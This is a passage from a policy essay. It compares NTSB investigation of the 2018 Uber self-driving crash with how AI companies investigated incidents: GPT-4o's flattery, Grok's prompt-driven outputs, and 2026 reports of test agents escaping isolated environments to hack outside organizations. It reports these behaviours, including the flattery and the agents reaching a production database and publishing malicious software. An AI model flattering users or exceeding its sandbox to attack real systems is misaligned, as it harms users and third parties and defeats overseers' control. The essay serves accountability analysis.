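Lawyers for crash victims object more to how the Board gathers its facts. The Board invites companies whose products were involved to join the investigation as "parties." The law firm Kreindler complains in *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review* that a manufacturer may take apart the wreckage of its own plane while the victims can't even send an observer. Edwards gives the usual justification, that the companies know how their products work and may learn how to make them safer. The companies must also sign a statement that they are not taking part to prepare for litigation, though they will still know what they learned if a lawsuit follows. The research organization RAND judged that the arrangement works well in most circumstances despite its conflicts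 of interest.

The objection to the party system seems stronger than any objection to the evidence rule. Victims who can't quote the Board can hire an expert to draw the same conclusion from the same facts, but nobody can repeat the first examination of a wreck. This would be less of a problem with AI, because a developer can copy a model and let each side experiment on its own copy.

### The crash in Tempe

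On the evening of March 18, 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road when a Volvo SUV hit her at 39 miles an hour. Uber's experimental driving system was in control, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses data the system recorded to reconstruct what it did.

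The system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other," then predicted its path from its past positions and the usual goal of that type of object. A vehicle, for example, normally continues along its lane. The system had no goal for objects classified as "other," so it assumed that they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system discarded its past positions and started again.

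| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
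| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors therefore detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the system kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds it calculated that it no longer could.

It then waited one second before responding. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so it had built in this delay, called "action suppression," during which the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over. The system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the system sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 meters per second squared, about 70 percent of the acceleration of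 gravity, and had designed the system not to brake hard if braking within that limit couldn't prevent a collision, even if hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

Even if the system had started braking immediately instead of losing that second, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 miles an hour, only slightly slower than it did. The system limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 meters per second squared in each second. Reaching full braking of 7 meters per second squared would have taken 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds, and the car had 1.2 seconds left. To avoid hitting her, the system needed to recognize earlier that she was crossing.

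The Board concentrated on what Uber had built around the system's classifications. It did not explain why the system mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle, and said that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and had chosen to discard an object's history and to suppress braking. These design rules are much easier to link to Uber's decisions than a daily-dosing feature is to link to a developer's. Investigators could also read the system's successive classifications in its log. A chatbot's log contains only the conversation, so investigators of the overdose would need interpretability research to produce a similar record.

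Uber had also turned off a safeguard. The Volvo's own automatic braking shut off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an obvious interest in that result, and it assumed in the simulation that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, sent the same model of car toward a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and left Volvo's system on, so engineers could evidently solve the conflict.

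### Probable cause and safety culture

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

The Board listed three failures by Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine.

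The evidence about Uber is detailed:

- Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators sometimes met people crossing away from crosswalks. It trained operators for this but had not designed the software for it.
- About five months before the crash, it reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.
- It had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors said they rarely looked at the recordings.
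- It had no safety division and no company-wide safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management.

Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place." That is close to calling the crash legally foreseeable. He also accused Uber itself of automation complacency, because it had removed the second operator when testing was going well.

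The car would probably not have killed Herzberg if the operator had been watching or if Volvo's braking system had been on. The facts therefore don't explain why the Board called the operator's failure "the probable cause" and Uber's failures only contributing factors. Even an agency that assigns no blame can influence who is blamed by choosing which cause to put first. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield et al., 2000), RAND's study of the Board, had already recommended a more expansive statement of causation.

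### Who answered for it

Prosecutors charged only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. In March 2019, eight months before the Board finished its report, an Arizona county attorney who had reviewed the case announced no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide from September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment in July 2023, and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

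The evidence rule was more useful to Uber than to her because it covers civil suits for damages, where the likely defendant is a company. Its text does not mention criminal trials, in which the person at the controls may be the defendant.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish warned of a similar outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argues, a human operator may absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails. EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, summarizes the idea by saying that this protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, and can happen by accident or by design. Nguyen and colleagues liken this to their finding that some mock jurors moved an AI system's share of the blame to its user or its victim.

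Vasquez is not an ideal example of Elish's idea, because she knew that Uber prohibited using a phone while the car was moving and watched a show anyway. But the idea only requires that the operator take more of the responsibility than her part in the failure justifies, so she can be partly at fault. The Board considered prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and said that people are consistently very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber gave one person that task for hours, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and rarely checked on her. It therefore seems disproportionate that only she faced a criminal charge.

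A less sinister explanation is that it's easier to prove one person watched television than to prove a company's many decisions added up to a crime. Uber still faced some consequences, as it quickly settled with Herzberg's family and took more than 90 test cars off Arizona's roads. The crumple zone therefore describes the criminal case fairly well, but not who compensated the family.

A chatbot often has no operator, so the nearest human may be the person it harms. The woman with arthritis had no training, no warning and no second source to check. If people blamed her for following the answer, she would be a clearer example of a moral crumple zone than Vasquez.

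### When companies investigate themselves

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In a detailed account published on May 2, the company attributed the behavior to changes in its training. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

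OpenAI also acknowledged releasing the update even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off and the company had no specific test for flattery. It went ahead because its other tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version, and it later called this the wrong decision. These admissions are more useful for judging the company than tracing the flattery to a feature inside the model would be. The account is weaker as evidence of what caused the flattery, because OpenAI described no experiment in which it retrained the model without the new reward to see whether the flattery went away.

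OpenAI's account has no protection like the Board's. GPT-4o is the model in several of the wrongful-death suits against the company, and the plaintiffs can try to use the account as evidence. Lawyers might reasonably advise a company in this position to disclose less after its next incident.

xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, said less. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's standing instructions and bypassed its review process. It did not name the person or explain how one person could do this. Three months earlier, an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee for another change, which told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Both explanations may be true, but after the first incident, the more important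 question is why the company had not made such changes harder. An employee who breaks a rule can become a crumple zone as easily as an operator can. xAI did promise stricter reviews and began publishing Grok's instructions.

In July Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI looked for the cause by removing parts of Grok's instructions and testing the results. It identified several lines as the main causes, including instructions not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. Outdated code had put these lines into use for 16 hours. xAI's experiments provided better evidence than it had offered in May, and they didn't require examining the model's internals.

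However, xAI also said that the problem was independent of the underlying language model, which doesn't follow from the experiment. If removing an instruction stops the behavior, the instruction was necessary for it, but so was a model that responded to the instruction by praising Hitler. To separate the model's contribution from the instruction's, xAI would have had to give the same instructions to other models. If most of them had only become rude, Grok's training would also need explaining.

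No user or rogue employee was to blame for the incidents of 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into outside systems. *Anthropic says its AI models also hacked three organizations on their own* (Moon, 2026) identifies the target as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found three incidents in its own security tests, which were supposed to run in isolated environments. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model got into a production database, another published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

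In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported further unauthorized actions by both companies' agents during security evaluations. In September, Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case at Anthropic.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), the models hacked the organizations "on their own." That may be a fair description, since nobody told them to attack those organizations, but people had built the test environments, given the models security tasks and decided how closely to watch them. Alspach reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its transcripts two days later. An investigator would want to know why the company had not found the incidents earlier. Transcripts are a sensible place to start,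 but they record what a model wrote and did, not what was happening inside it.

| Incident | Cause the company named | What it examined | What an outside investigator should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Reward signals in training | Training changes, test results and the decision to release | Why was there no test for flattery? |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorized change to the instructions | How the instructions had changed | Why could one person still bypass review? |
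| Grok, July 2025 | Outdated code and certain instructions | The effect of removing instructions | Why did this model respond to them so badly? |
| Anthropic's agents, July 2026 | Models that got out of their test environments | Transcripts of the tests | Who checked the isolation, and who was monitoring? |

OpenAI's and xAI's accounts don't describe any examination of the models' internal features. A trace might help most with the July 2025 incident, because it could show whether the instructions had activated something like the toxic persona feature that OpenAI's researchers found in GPT-4o. The table's questions about the other three incidents are mainly about what people did.

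### Reporting duties and outside investigators

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked the federal road safety regulator to require safety reports from all companies testing automated driving on public roads, and to evaluate those reports. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and such reports were voluntary at the time. In 2021 the regulator did order companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems.

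Reporting rules for AI models are newer and mostly concern much larger disasters than one overdose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers catastrophic harm, certain losses of control or thefts of a model that injure people, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The wrong dose probably wouldn't qualify, and the 2026 break-ins probably wouldn't either unless somebody was hurt. New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

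A report under the California law has to give the date of the incident, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, and nobody has to examine the model's internals.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must record and report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health, so the overdose could count if the chatbot ran on one of those models. The European Commission can also demand access to such a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. That power could be broad enough to let experts trace how the model produced a harmful answer, but the Act doesn't require the Commission to investigate each incident or to use interpretability when it does investigate.

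In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled partly on the NTSB, that would review plans, monitor systems in use and investigate failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) focuses on the evidence investigators would need. It proposes that companies keep records of what an agent did and which tools it used, and give investigators documentation of the system and access to it. Access could mean anything from asking the model questions to examining its parameters, so a law based on this proposal would have to specify which kind.

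The NTSB's powers could serve as a model for such a law. Edwards explains that its staff may enter an accident site and "do anything necessary to conduct an investigation," and that the Board alone decides how to test an aircraft. An AI investigator with similar powers could preserve the version of the model that gave the harmful answer, rerun the question, suppress features and order a retraining experiment, all without the developer's permission. The investigator would also need to interview employees and read their messages. The Board's most important findings about Uber concerned staffing, oversight and design choices, and it reached them without knowing why the system had misclassified Herzberg.

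Lawmakers could also copy the Board's evidence rule, which keeps the investigator's conclusions out of damages suits but lets courts see the factual reports. The woman with arthritis could then use a trace of the daily-dosing feature, but not the investigator's opinion of the developer. She should also have the right to send her own expert, which crash victims lack. The developer's experts would take part in the investigation, as Uber's and Volvo's did, and hers could run the same tests on another copy of the model.
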